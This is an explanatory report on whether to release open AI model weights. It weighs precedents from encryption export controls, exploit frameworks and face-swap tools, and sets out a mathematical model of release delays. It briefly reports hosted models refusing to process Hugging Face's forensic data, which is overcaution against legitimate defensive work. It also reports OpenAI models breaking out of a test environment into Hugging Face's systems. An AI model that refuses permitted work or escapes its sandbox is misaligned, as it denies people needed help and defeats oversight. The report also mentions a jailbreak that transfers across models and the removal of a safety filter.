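# What the spread of encryption, exploit frameworks and face-swap software implies for releasing open model weights

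## What is being decided when model weights are released?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China all publish weights. Other developers offer hosted models, whose weights stay on the provider's computers and which users can reach only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers only hosted models, while Google publishes some models and hosts its strongest. Researchers, companies and governments have argued since 2019 about whether the most capable models should ever be open to download. In July 2026, with Chinese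 open-weight models close behind the best American hosted ones, officials in Washington began to talk of banning some of the Chinese models.

### What a download gives its user

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives away the part that is expensive to produce. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, and that anyone could then run it on rented chips for about $4 an hour. Weights are stored as ordinary data files. The 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* (2026). A consumer hard drive can hold that much, although running a model of that size takes many specialised chips at once.

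A user who has the weights can do things that the provider of a hosted model forbids or allows only on its own terms. The most important is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples to change its behaviour. Users can also quantise a model (store each weight less precisely, so that cheaper hardware can run it) or merge it with another. They can run it on their own machines, so a hospital or a bank need not send confidential records to an outside company. Researchers can examine what happens inside the model, which they need to do to explain its behaviour. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that a copy nobody can withdraw is useful in itself, because providers regularly retire hosted models and scientists then cannot repeat their experiments.

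The provider of a hosted model can monitor its use, refuse requests and withdraw access. Anthropic, for instance, automatically screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A developer who publishes weights gives up these powers. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, notes that the developer can neither see what users do nor take the model away from them.

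Nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them. A developer can delete the files from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, but every downloaded copy works as well as the original, and its holder can pass it on. Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. Weights can also spread after a limited release. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and about a week later they were on the open internet. Released models are also harder to fix. A provider can change a hosted model for every user at once, but nobody has to install a corrected version of downloaded weights, and Seger and colleagues point out that people who misuse a model have good reason to keep the old one.

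People often call such models "open source", which overstates what the user gets. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) reserves that term for systems that people may use, study, modify and share. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without the training data and code. Many licences also carry conditions. Llama 2's barred commercial use by developers with more than 700 million monthly users, but it is still an open-weight model because anyone can download it.

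### Three precedents

Open weights are a recent case of dual-use software, meaning software that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the term more narrowly, applying "dual-use foundation model" to large, broadly trained models that do well, or that someone could easily make do well, at tasks threatening national security or public safety. People on both sides of the argument cite three older cases. Strong encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. It protects both bank customers and criminals, and the US government long restricted its export. An exploit is a piece of code that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend. Exploit frameworks such as Metasploit package many exploits behind one interface, which both security testers and intruders use. Face-swap programs put one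 person's face on another's body in a video, and people use them for parody and for fake pornography.

People arguing about the release of model weights cite specific precedents. Kapoor and colleagues cite Metasploit and face-swapping as tools that misusers had before open models arrived. Some commenters told NTIA that the court rulings treating source code as protected speech, one of them from the encryption dispute, would also cover weights, as the agency records in the chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

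### Six claims

Three documents published between September 2023 and July 2024 shaped the current debate. Seger and colleagues, led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued for holding back some future models. Kapoor and colleagues, most of them at universities and open-source organisations, asked how much of the danger was new. NTIA, which Biden's executive order had told to study the question, received 332 public comments. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time but did not rule them out later, and it advised the government to monitor and be ready to act. Six claims recur in these documents and in most later writing on the subject.

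Opponents of restriction rely most on the argument that spread is inevitable because others will release something equivalent. In its careful form, the argument is about when models spread and what other countries do. NTIA expected the abilities of leading hosted models to appear in open ones "within months or years". It warned that if other countries able to build such models do not restrict them, the risks will persist whatever the United States does, while investment and talent may move abroad. Some of the best support for the argument comes from Seger and colleagues, who favour restraint. By their figures, GPT-3, OpenAI's strongest model in June 2020, cost at least $4.6 million to train, and by September 2022 a developer could in theory have matched it for $450,000. But they also report that training a model at the frontier already cost $10 million to $100 million in computing and was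 heading for billions, so only a few organisations can release the strongest model at any given moment. Each of them has a real choice, even if it only affects when everyone else gets a model that strong.

Hardly anyone disputes that releasing model weights is irreversible. Seger and colleagues say there is no "undo" function, and Kapoor and colleagues, who are much friendlier to open release, also call it irreversible. The disagreement is over what follows. Seger and colleagues argue that developers must take more care before publication, because they can do nothing about a dangerous ability they discover afterwards. NTIA concluded that a rule against publishing weights works best on models that are not yet out, so the government should ask what a future model would add to those already in circulation. By that test, each release weakens the case for withholding the next model of similar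 strength.

The claim that the added risk is small beside existing tools belongs above all to Kapoor and colleagues. They call the quantity marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with other technology, including hosted models. Anyone who alleges a danger, they argue, should take six steps:

1. name the threat and the attacker;
2. describe the risk as it stands without open models;
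3. describe the existing defences;
4. give evidence of added risk;
5. judge how easily new defences could meet it;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven published misuse studies and found six incomplete. They then used the steps to assess two kinds of misuse themselves. They judged the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had Metasploit and fuzzers (programs that feed malformed input to software until it breaks) and defenders can use the same models. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop and face-swapping software already existed, but a fine-tuned open model lets a novice make images of a particular person, and many image models run on a phone or laptop.

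Even the claim's best-known defenders do not say it holds in every case. They also say that their framework cannot be used to weigh benefits against risks or to identify dangers that nobody has foreseen. NTIA adopted the idea but cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another. Seger and colleagues granted in 2023 that models had arguably not crossed the threshold for the most extreme harms. They based their case on the next generation of models, which they thought developers should presume capable of such harms.

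Advocates of open release also argue that openness helps defenders more than attackers, by analogy with ordinary software, where publishing the code lets many people find and fix its flaws. According to NTIA, this benefit might carry over to open models because firms can use them on sensitive data without sharing that data with outsiders, and security testers can imitate attackers who have the same model. Kapoor and colleagues add that defenders have better access to their own systems, so fast automated analysis should favour them.

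Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that the analogy with software breaks down. They use a test from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, two researchers on AI governance, which asks among other things whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether a complete remedy exists and how easily it reaches everyone. Software passes because attackers tend to find the flaws regardless, a patch usually fixes them, and automatic updates deliver it. With a model, the developer often cannot find the cause of a fault inside the weights, the fix is partial, and users of downloaded copies may never apply it. The two groups are also partly discussing different problems. Kapoor and colleagues mean flaws in other people's software, which a model can help to find and patch, whereas Seger and colleagues mostly mean flaws in the model itself and harms, such as biological weapons, that no software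 update can fix.

Those who would hold models back say that delay gives society useful time to prepare. This claim is hard to dismiss because it is modest. Seger and colleagues write that some models will be too risky to open at first but may become safe to open as society grows more resilient. They mainly propose staged release, which gives access in steps, to chosen users or in weaker versions first. A developer offers successively larger models through an interface, watches what people do with each and fixes problems before the next step. If many fixes are needed, the developer learns that publishing the weights would go badly, because users could undo every fix. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that competitors may take the market in the meantime and that people who would have benefited have to wait.

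The precedent for staged release is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in four sizes between February and November 2019 because it feared mass disinformation. Kapoor and colleagues note that the company found no evidence of misuse in that time. This proves little, because the caution may have worked or there may have been nothing to guard against. NTIA saw that, without restricting any models, officials could use the interval between hosted and open models to test the hosted ones for early warning of what open ones will do later.

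The remaining claim is that licences and safeguards restrain misuse. Developers who publish weights rely on it whenever they forbid certain uses in a licence, attach a filter or train a model to refuse. None of the three documents supports it without qualification. NTIA thought that weakening a model's ability to produce dangerous information before release might help, but said that nobody yet understood how well safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies running open models for customers know which models they run, so developers might arrange some monitoring with them. They add that safeguards on hosted models also fail, and that a fair comparison has to count those failures.

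However, Seger and colleagues report that a user could remove the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code. They also cite an attack in which automatically generated strings of characters make a model comply with harmful requests. Researchers developed it on two open models, but it also worked on the hosted models GPT-4, Bard and Claude, so opening one model can expose others. According to all three documents, licences are hard to enforce.

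### The argument in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but gave only a few partners access because of the model's skill at hacking. Commentators warned that an open-weight equivalent would arrive before anyone had fixed the world's software. Nathan Lambert replied in his newsletter Interconnects, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026), that people had also feared open models after GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both waves of fear had passed. He argued that the critics were treating the gap between open and hosted models as fixed, and were turning a specific worry about hacking into a general case against openness.

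Lambert also doubted that releasing the weights would arm many people. Based on a rough guess at its size, he estimated that a model like Mythos would need about a hundred Nvidia H100 chips to run, at a cost of some $10,000 a day, which would keep it out of reach of most people who could download the files. Three years earlier, Seger and colleagues had objected to this kind of reasoning because an attacker who needs one critical flaw may need only a few runs.

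Lambert thinks open developers take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a hosted model's abilities, and he called that delay "a total blessing". He also conceded that hacking might prove to be a red line, beyond which releasing weights becomes "morally grey", and said that image models had already crossed their own. He opposes a ban mostly because he thinks open models will be built anyway. In his view, a country that stops building the best ones loses its influence over them, and another country becomes the centre of the technology.

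By the summer, that other country was plainly China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wrote that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese and cited an official British estimate that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best hosted ones at hacking. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of training its own model on the outputs of one of Anthropic's, a practice called distillation, and the Treasury secretary spoke of sanctions. Moonshot had already denied such accusations.

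On 24 July Nvidia posted an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with 25 signatories including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue mainly that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use, and that premature restrictions drive innovation overseas. They also argue that relying on a few hosted models creates single points of failure. They do not claim that the added risk is small. Advocates could point to an incident that month in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said that it used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading American hosted models refused to process the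 forensic data.

OpenAI and Google signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* within days. By August it had more than 250 signatories, including Amazon and Lambert's Interconnects, but Anthropic still had not signed. As ComplexDiscovery noted, many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run downloaded models, and Meta and Mistral publish weights.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July. He wrote that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would miss the people he worries about, because those planning cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he said open weights may carry a higher risk than hosted models, because guardrails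 and monitoring are so hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. He also rejected the assumption that broad access favours defenders, giving biology as a counterexample. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence takes years.

Instead of a ban, he asked for tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or hosted. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argued that Anthropic's proposals would ban everything that makes open-weight models good, and pointed out that the company has published none of its own.

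Both sides reject a ban, accept that release is permanent, and would deal with unlawful distillation through targeted law. They disagree about whether a government should require a model to pass a test before its weights are released, or wait for what the signatories call "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. The claim that others will release an equivalent model anyway also depends heavily on what the Chinese government does. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. In Webster's reading, the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

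## How can we tell whether a restriction slowed anything?

Strong encryption, exploit frameworks and face-swap programs are all easy to get today, but this does not show that the rules against them did nothing, because the tools might have spread sooner without those rules. To measure a delay, a researcher has to specify which event the rule delayed and estimate when it would otherwise have happened. The delay may also differ between groups of users, since a rule that stops an amateur may not hinder a foreign intelligence service.

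### Four dates

People who argue about the spread of a restricted tool tend to have one of four dates in mind, and they often confuse one with another.

- **First public copy:** the day when people outside the approved group can get the tool itself, through a release, a leak or a theft.
- **First adequate substitute:** the day when some other tool gives a particular user roughly the same ability.
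- **Wide use:** the point at which many people are actually using the tool or its substitutes.
- **Measurable harm:** the point at which misuse shows up in records such as attack counts or police reports.

These dates can fall in almost any order. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 and its release of the largest version. Before that release, two master's students at Brown University published their own replication, which Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, cite as part of the dispute over OpenAI's caution. If the replication was good enough to count as a substitute, the substitute came before the public copy.

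A copy can also be public long before it is widely used. Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, so a small hospital can download the model on the same day as a national laboratory and still be unable to run it.

Harm is the hardest of the four to date, because someone has to notice it first. The same problem arises with software flaws. *What Does Success Mean in CVD?*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American body that helps researchers and software makers handle newly found flaws, lists six events in the life of a flaw: the vendor becomes aware of it, a fix is ready, the fix is deployed, the public becomes aware, an exploit is made public and attacks are observed. The list refers to observed attacks because an attack that nobody detects leaves no date. It also separates having a fix from deploying it, and a defender who has only obtained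 a powerful model is like a vendor with a finished patch that no customer has installed.

### The missing comparison

The length of a delay is the gap between the date something happened and the date it would have happened without the restriction. Nobody can observe the second date. A tool getting out does not prove that the restriction failed, because the tool might have got out years earlier without it. For the same reason, the lack of misuse during GPT-2's staged release could not show whether OpenAI's caution had worked. Researchers have three main ways to estimate the second date, all imperfect.

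The simplest way to tell is to compare countries with and without the restriction. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia and several other countries, and China restricts it too. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether scientists in those countries used it less. They trained a program to recognise abstracts that ChatGPT had polished, partly from words it overuses, such as "delve", and ran it on preprints (papers that scientists post before peer review). By August 2023 the program flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries where ChatGPT was allowed.

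A ban on ChatGPT is unlikely to have doubled its use. Most of the gap must come from some other difference between the countries, such as how much scientists want help with writing in English, and that difference could hide a real effect of the restriction. Bao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison among Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was again somewhat higher where ChatGPT was prohibited. They reasonably conclude that there is no evidence that the restriction reduced use, but demand may also differ between China and South Korea.

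Bao and colleagues also have the least data for the period when a delay would show. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, when it had almost no rivals, estimated use in biology and medicine was the same in restricted countries as elsewhere. In computing, physics and related fields, it was about two percentage points lower in restricted countries, from a base of a few per cent. That difference is not statistically significant, but there could have been a brief delay that the study could not detect. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may be unusually motivated to find a way round a block.

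Another approach is to compare the same place before and after a rule changes. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks from the end of March 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 software developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, with developers in Austria and France as the comparison group. Comparing neighbouring countries removes the effect of anything that affected all three at once, such as the approach of Easter. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software version on a given day fell by about half for the first two working days, then recovered. There was no clear effect on developers who listed no organisation, or on the total activity of either group.

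Meanwhile, more Italians turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise the country a user is in, and to Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. Kreitmeir and Raschky think developers probably produced less because they spent time getting round the block. If so, the ban delayed professional users by about two days, and the people it held up were doing legitimate work.

However, evasion also makes such a ban hard to study. *Beyond Code* (2025), which estimated an immediate 8.7% fall in Italian developers' productivity, notes that the data count people who kept using ChatGPT through a VPN as restricted, which weakens the measured effect. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. The Italian studies therefore measure the effect of losing one product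 and do not show what losing the whole capability would have done.

The choice of measure matters just as much. Booters are websites that flood a target with traffic to knock it offline, for a few dollars a month. Their operators call them tools for testing servers, but most customers use them illegally. In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 of the largest. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that over half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day. Yet the returning sites drew 80–90% fewer visitors than before, and the worldwide volume of attacks fell by 20–40% for at most about six weeks. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had hardly any effect on attacks. The first round therefore caused a delay of about a day if we measure how quickly sites returned, but some weeks if we measure attacks.

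Police tend to act against booters just before Christmas, when gaming and attacks both increase, so comparing only December with November would make a successful operation look weaker than it was. Comparing trends across countries again helps. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, according to earlier research recounted by Vu and colleagues. Without that comparison, the advertisements would seem to have failed. Their effect vanished soon after they stopped.

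Often there is no other country or earlier period to compare with, because a developer withholds one model from the whole world once. The remaining method is to list the substitutes people could have used at the time. Kapoor and colleagues base their marginal-risk argument on this method. It works for a single event, but the result depends heavily on which substitutes count as adequate. Commey defines adequacy for a stated capability and period, since a model may be good at finding software flaws but unable to carry out an intrusion by itself.

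Even a stronger model can fail as a substitute if it refuses the task. In July 2026, hosted models that would have counted as more than adequate on a capability test refused to process Hugging Face's forensic data, so Hugging Face had to use GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers.

Shevlane and Dafoe object to using the count to argue, as researchers often do, that publishing is harmless because another group will soon publish the same thing. They think a researcher should leave this out of the decision and ask what the whole field should do. Otherwise every group can truthfully point to the others and nobody holds back. I agree that this is the right question for a field or a government, but their objection does not change the measurement.

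 If one laboratory withholds a model and another publishes its equal a month later, the withholding bought a month.

### Delay for whom?

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in response to the GPT-2 dispute, and Seger and colleagues later borrowed their test for whether openness helps attackers or defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that publishing research makes the most difference to people who can use it but could not have discovered it themselves, so a single figure for "the delay" is misleading. They call this group the "Goldilocks zone". The most expert attackers lie above it because they would have made the discovery anyway, and people who cannot follow the research lie below it.

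Who benefits from a release depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight mainly helps strong teams that were already close. Ready-made exploit code also helps people with hardly any skill. Model weights are especially useful to people who could not afford to train the model themselves. Withholding weights should therefore mostly delay those who lack money, and do little to slow a state with its own laboratories.

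Withholding a model may still be useful when a state could build it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue for counting all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable, since many have less talent and computing power. They note that defenders differ too. Those at a large online platform may be the people most likely to make the discovery independently, in which case publication gives them little. Publication may help a volunteer who maintains a piece of open-source software much more.

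### Commey's model

Daniel Commey turned these ideas into a mathematical model in July 2026. In it, a developer withholds a dual-use AI model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, look for a substitute, and so do defenders spread across many organisations. Each group waits a random length of time to get one.

Commey assumes that the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so a group's chance of succeeding in the coming week is the same however long it has already waited. A single rate then describes each group. If the adversaries' rate is s per year, their average wait is 1/s years, and the chance that they still have no substitute after t years is e^(−st). The rates of separate routes add up, so an adversary that can steal the weights, distil a hosted model or download a foreign one has the sum of the three rates, and each new route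 shortens its average wait.

Commey's baseline gives sophisticated adversaries a rate s of 0.95 and defenders a rate d of 0.70. To find out who gains from the restriction, he adds up the time each group spends with the capability, giving later years less weight. With a discount rate r, adversaries get s/(s + r) of what immediate release would have given them, and defenders get d/(d + r). At his discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get about 73% and defenders about 67%. The fraction rises with a group's rate, so restriction gives adversaries the advantage in access exactly when s is greater than d.

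The same numbers show what a release would add for each group. Anyone who would have found a substitute by a given date is no better off on that date because of the release. The gain for a group is therefore the chance that a member would still lack a substitute, multiplied by how useful the model is to the group. The table shows this gain after one year, assuming the model is equally useful to every group.

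| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Chance of having no substitute after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
| Opportunistic attackers | close to 0 | very long | close to 1 |

Here, release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, as advocates of open weights would hope, but it helps opportunistic attackers most because they had no other way to get the capability. Sophisticated adversaries can also gain more than defenders. If defenders find substitutes quickly (d = 1.5) and adversaries slowly (s = 0.2), release adds 0.82 for the adversaries and only 0.22 for the defenders. Adversaries can gain more even when they find substitutes faster than defenders, if the model is several times more useful for attack than for defence. Commey says explicitly that s > d does not settle whether to release.

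### Whether defenders deploy first

A developer can also give a model to chosen defenders some time before publishing it. Software security has long had a similar practice, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and gives it a protected period to write a patch before the public hears of the flaw. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) treated the length of that period as a policy choice and studied when disclosure should come. They point out that the period itself affects how quickly the vendor produces a patch and how good the patch is.

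CERT/CC has a method for testing whether such a window achieved more than luck would have. *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?* (Householder and Spring, 2022) works out every order in which the six events in a flaw's life can occur. CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* then assumes that every event that could come next is equally likely at each step. On that assumption, a fix is ready before the public learns of the flaw in 11% of cases, and users have installed it before attacks begin in about 19%. By comparison, CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* reports that Microsoft had a fix ready before public awareness for 2,610 of 2,694 flaws (97%) between 2017 and 2020. That is far more than luck would produce, but the figure covers a rich vendor repairing its own products and does not show how soon customers installed the fixes.

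Real events are not equally likely, and Commey's formula allows for that by giving each side its own speed. Let m be the rate at which the chosen defenders finish deploying their protection, s the adversaries' rate of finding a substitute, as before, and t the length of the window in years. The defenders succeed if they finish before the adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. At any moment u, the chance that they finish just then is proportional to m × e^(−mu), and the chance that the adversaries are still without a substitute is e^(−su). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

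P = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t)).

The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

At Commey's baseline rates of m = 2.5 and s = 0.95 per year, defenders need about five months on average and adversaries a little over a year. The chance that defenders deploy first within a one-year window is (2.5/3.45) × (1 − e^(−3.45)) ≈ 0.72 × 0.97, or about 0.70.

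In Commey's example of a bad case, m = 0.5 and s = 4, so defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. The fraction is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the bracket is 0.99, so the chance is about 0.11. A longer window would hardly help, because the chance can never exceed one in nine at these speeds. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise it to about 0.20. The window's length matters more in the first case, where cutting it to three months would lower the chance from 0.70 to about 0.42.

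When a developer announces a year's head start, we can't judge how much it helps security without knowing how fast the recipients can act. Shevlane and Dafoe's examples suggest that remedies can spread slowly outside software. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. In another case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which can't be fixed with a patch.

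### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the developer keeps to its announced plan, that the rates stay constant and that each group finds substitutes independently of the others. It also treats access as all or nothing, which rules out partial substitutes. The window formula describes one representative deployment and leaves out faulty fixes and leaks from the chosen recipients.

The assumption of independence is probably the most doubtful for AI. When another developer publishes comparable weights, adversaries and defenders get their substitute on the same day, and Commey acknowledges that his model excludes such common shocks. The constant rate is also questionable, because a rival that needs several months to train an equivalent has almost no chance of producing a substitute in the first few weeks, whereas an exponential wait makes the chance as high then as at any other time.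 In that case the formula is likely to understate how much a short window can achieve. Arora and colleagues' point about protected periods suggests that m may itself depend on t, because a deadline changes how people work.

Commey calls his inputs illustrative, and no one has measured them. His full model also weighs benefits, misuse and irreversible losses, and he ran it on 2,048 combinations of inputs. Permanently controlled access came out best in 18% of them, compared with 8% when he narrowed the input ranges and 32% when he widened them. He says these percentages can't be interpreted as probabilities.

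Commey lists six quantities that someone would have to measure before the model could guide a real decision. They include how long sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute by any route, how long different defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how many attackers would be enabled only by an easy public release. The gap between the release dates of hosted and open models, the figure people quote most often, is not one of the six. Commey wants developers to record who received early access, what they deployed and when. Without such records, nobody can tell whether early access gave defenders a real head start or was a privilege that protected no one.

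## Did export controls slow the spread of strong encryption?

The United States restricted exports of strong encryption until January 2000. *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a National Research Council report requested by Congress, describes the government's main aim as delaying the spread of strong encryption around the world. Senior intelligence officials did not expect the restrictions to hold for ever, and accepted that in the long run they would be able to read less and less of the world's traffic. The government also wanted to monitor the industry, since American companies had to show officials any encryption product they hoped to export.

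### Keys

An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros. Someone without the key can try every possible key until one works, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys. A computer fast enough to try them all in one second would need about 18 hours to try every 56-bit key, and about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in the 1970s, used 56 bits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cracked it in July 1998 (Livingston, 2000, *Beware of Web servers' weak security standards*).

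Secure websites also have a public key. At the time, browsers usually used it to send the server a secret from which both sides made the session key. An attacker breaks a public key by solving a mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number. This is much quicker than trying every key, so public keys have to be far longer than session keys. In 2002 most experts recommended at least 1,024 bits, and a researcher had said he could break a 512-bit key in about six weeks with ordinary office computers, according to Netcraft, a British company that surveys web servers.

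### What the rules allowed

American law put encryption products on the munitions list, alongside weapons, so a company needed the State Department's approval to export them. The department could take as long as it liked to decide and could refuse on very general grounds, and no court could review its decision. The Commerce Department had a separate list for dual-use goods with looser rules, a 120-day limit on decisions and a right of appeal to a judge.

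In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that mass-market programs could move to the less restrictive export list if they used 40-bit keys with one of two specified ciphers. Their public keys could be no longer than 512 bits. To prove compliance, a company encrypted test data with a key from the State Department and sent back the result. Engineers came to call such software "export-grade".

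Many serious users abroad could get stronger encryption. Banks could usually get licences for it, and products made only for banking transactions could use keys of any length. The foreign offices of American companies could usually get it too, and most products for use in Canada needed no licence. Americans could make, buy and import any encryption they wanted at home, but in practice the rules held them back as well. As Jarvis and Martin point out in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, companies had to make a separate version for each market if they wanted to sell strong encryption at home, so they often made only the weak version and sold it everywhere.

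The Clinton administration tried to trade looser rules for access to encryption keys. From 1993 it promoted key escrow, which would give people strong encryption while federal agencies held copies of the keys and released them to police with a court order. In October 1996 it offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to building in a way to recover keys. A month later it moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list.

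### Ways round the rules

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. He had hurried to finish it because Joe Biden, then a senator, had added wording to a bill saying that the government should be able to recover the plain text of encrypted messages. Giving the program to other Americans was legal, but sending it abroad without a licence was a crime. Zimmermann said he had shared it only with fellow citizens, but copies reached the internet and soon spread around the world.

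US Customs began to investigate in 1993, and in 1996 federal prosecutors announced, without giving a reason, that they would bring no charges. Jarvis and Martin note that if prosecutors had persuaded a court that posting code online counted as exporting it, the government might have slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States too.

So the controls barely delayed the first public copy of PGP abroad, but few people used it. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI, told Jarvis and Martin that PGP was far too hard for the average person, and Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, called it "impossibly difficult to use".

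The rules also did not stop anyone from selling code printed in a book. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked for permission to export a diskette containing the source code from Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. The book had already sold about 15,000 copies, more than 1,500 of them overseas. The State Department ruled that the diskette was a defence article. A judge in Washington dismissed Karn's lawsuit in March 1996, and in November 1997 the Commerce Department also refused to let him export the diskette.

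In 1997, Zimmermann's company used the gap to export a new version of PGP legally. It published the source code as a set of books and shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages, corrected the errors and rebuilt the program. The controls created some tedious work for PGP's supporters.

Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics student, challenged the export rules. The government let people export hash functions, which check whether data has changed but do not hide it. Bernstein wrote a short program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into an encryption program, but failed for several years to get permission to publish it. He sued in February 1995 with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's support. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She later held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement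 to get official permission before speaking) because it set no deadline for decisions and allowed no court review. When the government moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, she struck down the new rules as well.

Some people now want courts to extend this ruling to model weights, but it had less legal force than its fame suggests. The government obtained a stay while it appealed. An appeals court agreed with Patel in May 1999 but later withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In Karn's case, the Washington judge had called similar constitutional claims "meritless".

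In early 2021, Jarvis and Martin asked eleven people who had taken part in these disputes why key escrow failed. Most credited the software industry, which had argued that foreign customers would buy elsewhere. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired Clinton's committee on encryption, remembered PGP as "background noise" and said that briefings to senior officials never treated the court cases as important. But Richard George, formerly of the National Security Agency, thought the courts had been the main cause. The interviewees were recalling events of 25 years earlier, and 44 of the 55 people approached did not take part. Still, their accounts suggest that the prospect of lost sales mattered more to politicians than the ways around the controls.

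### The relaxation of January 2000

On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration published rules that allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to non-government customers once officials had reviewed the product. They could also export products on general sale to governments. Exports to embargoed countries remained banned. In October the bureau let companies export to the European Union and eight other countries as soon as they had notified the bureau.

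The relaxation of export controls was large, but it did not end licensing. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) records 1,094 licence applications for encryption in the 2000 fiscal year, 37% fewer than the year before. Officials approved 842, refused nine and sent back the rest without a decision. According to EPIC, an American privacy group, the relaxation also weakened the position of people in other countries who wanted strict controls.

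### What people abroad could buy

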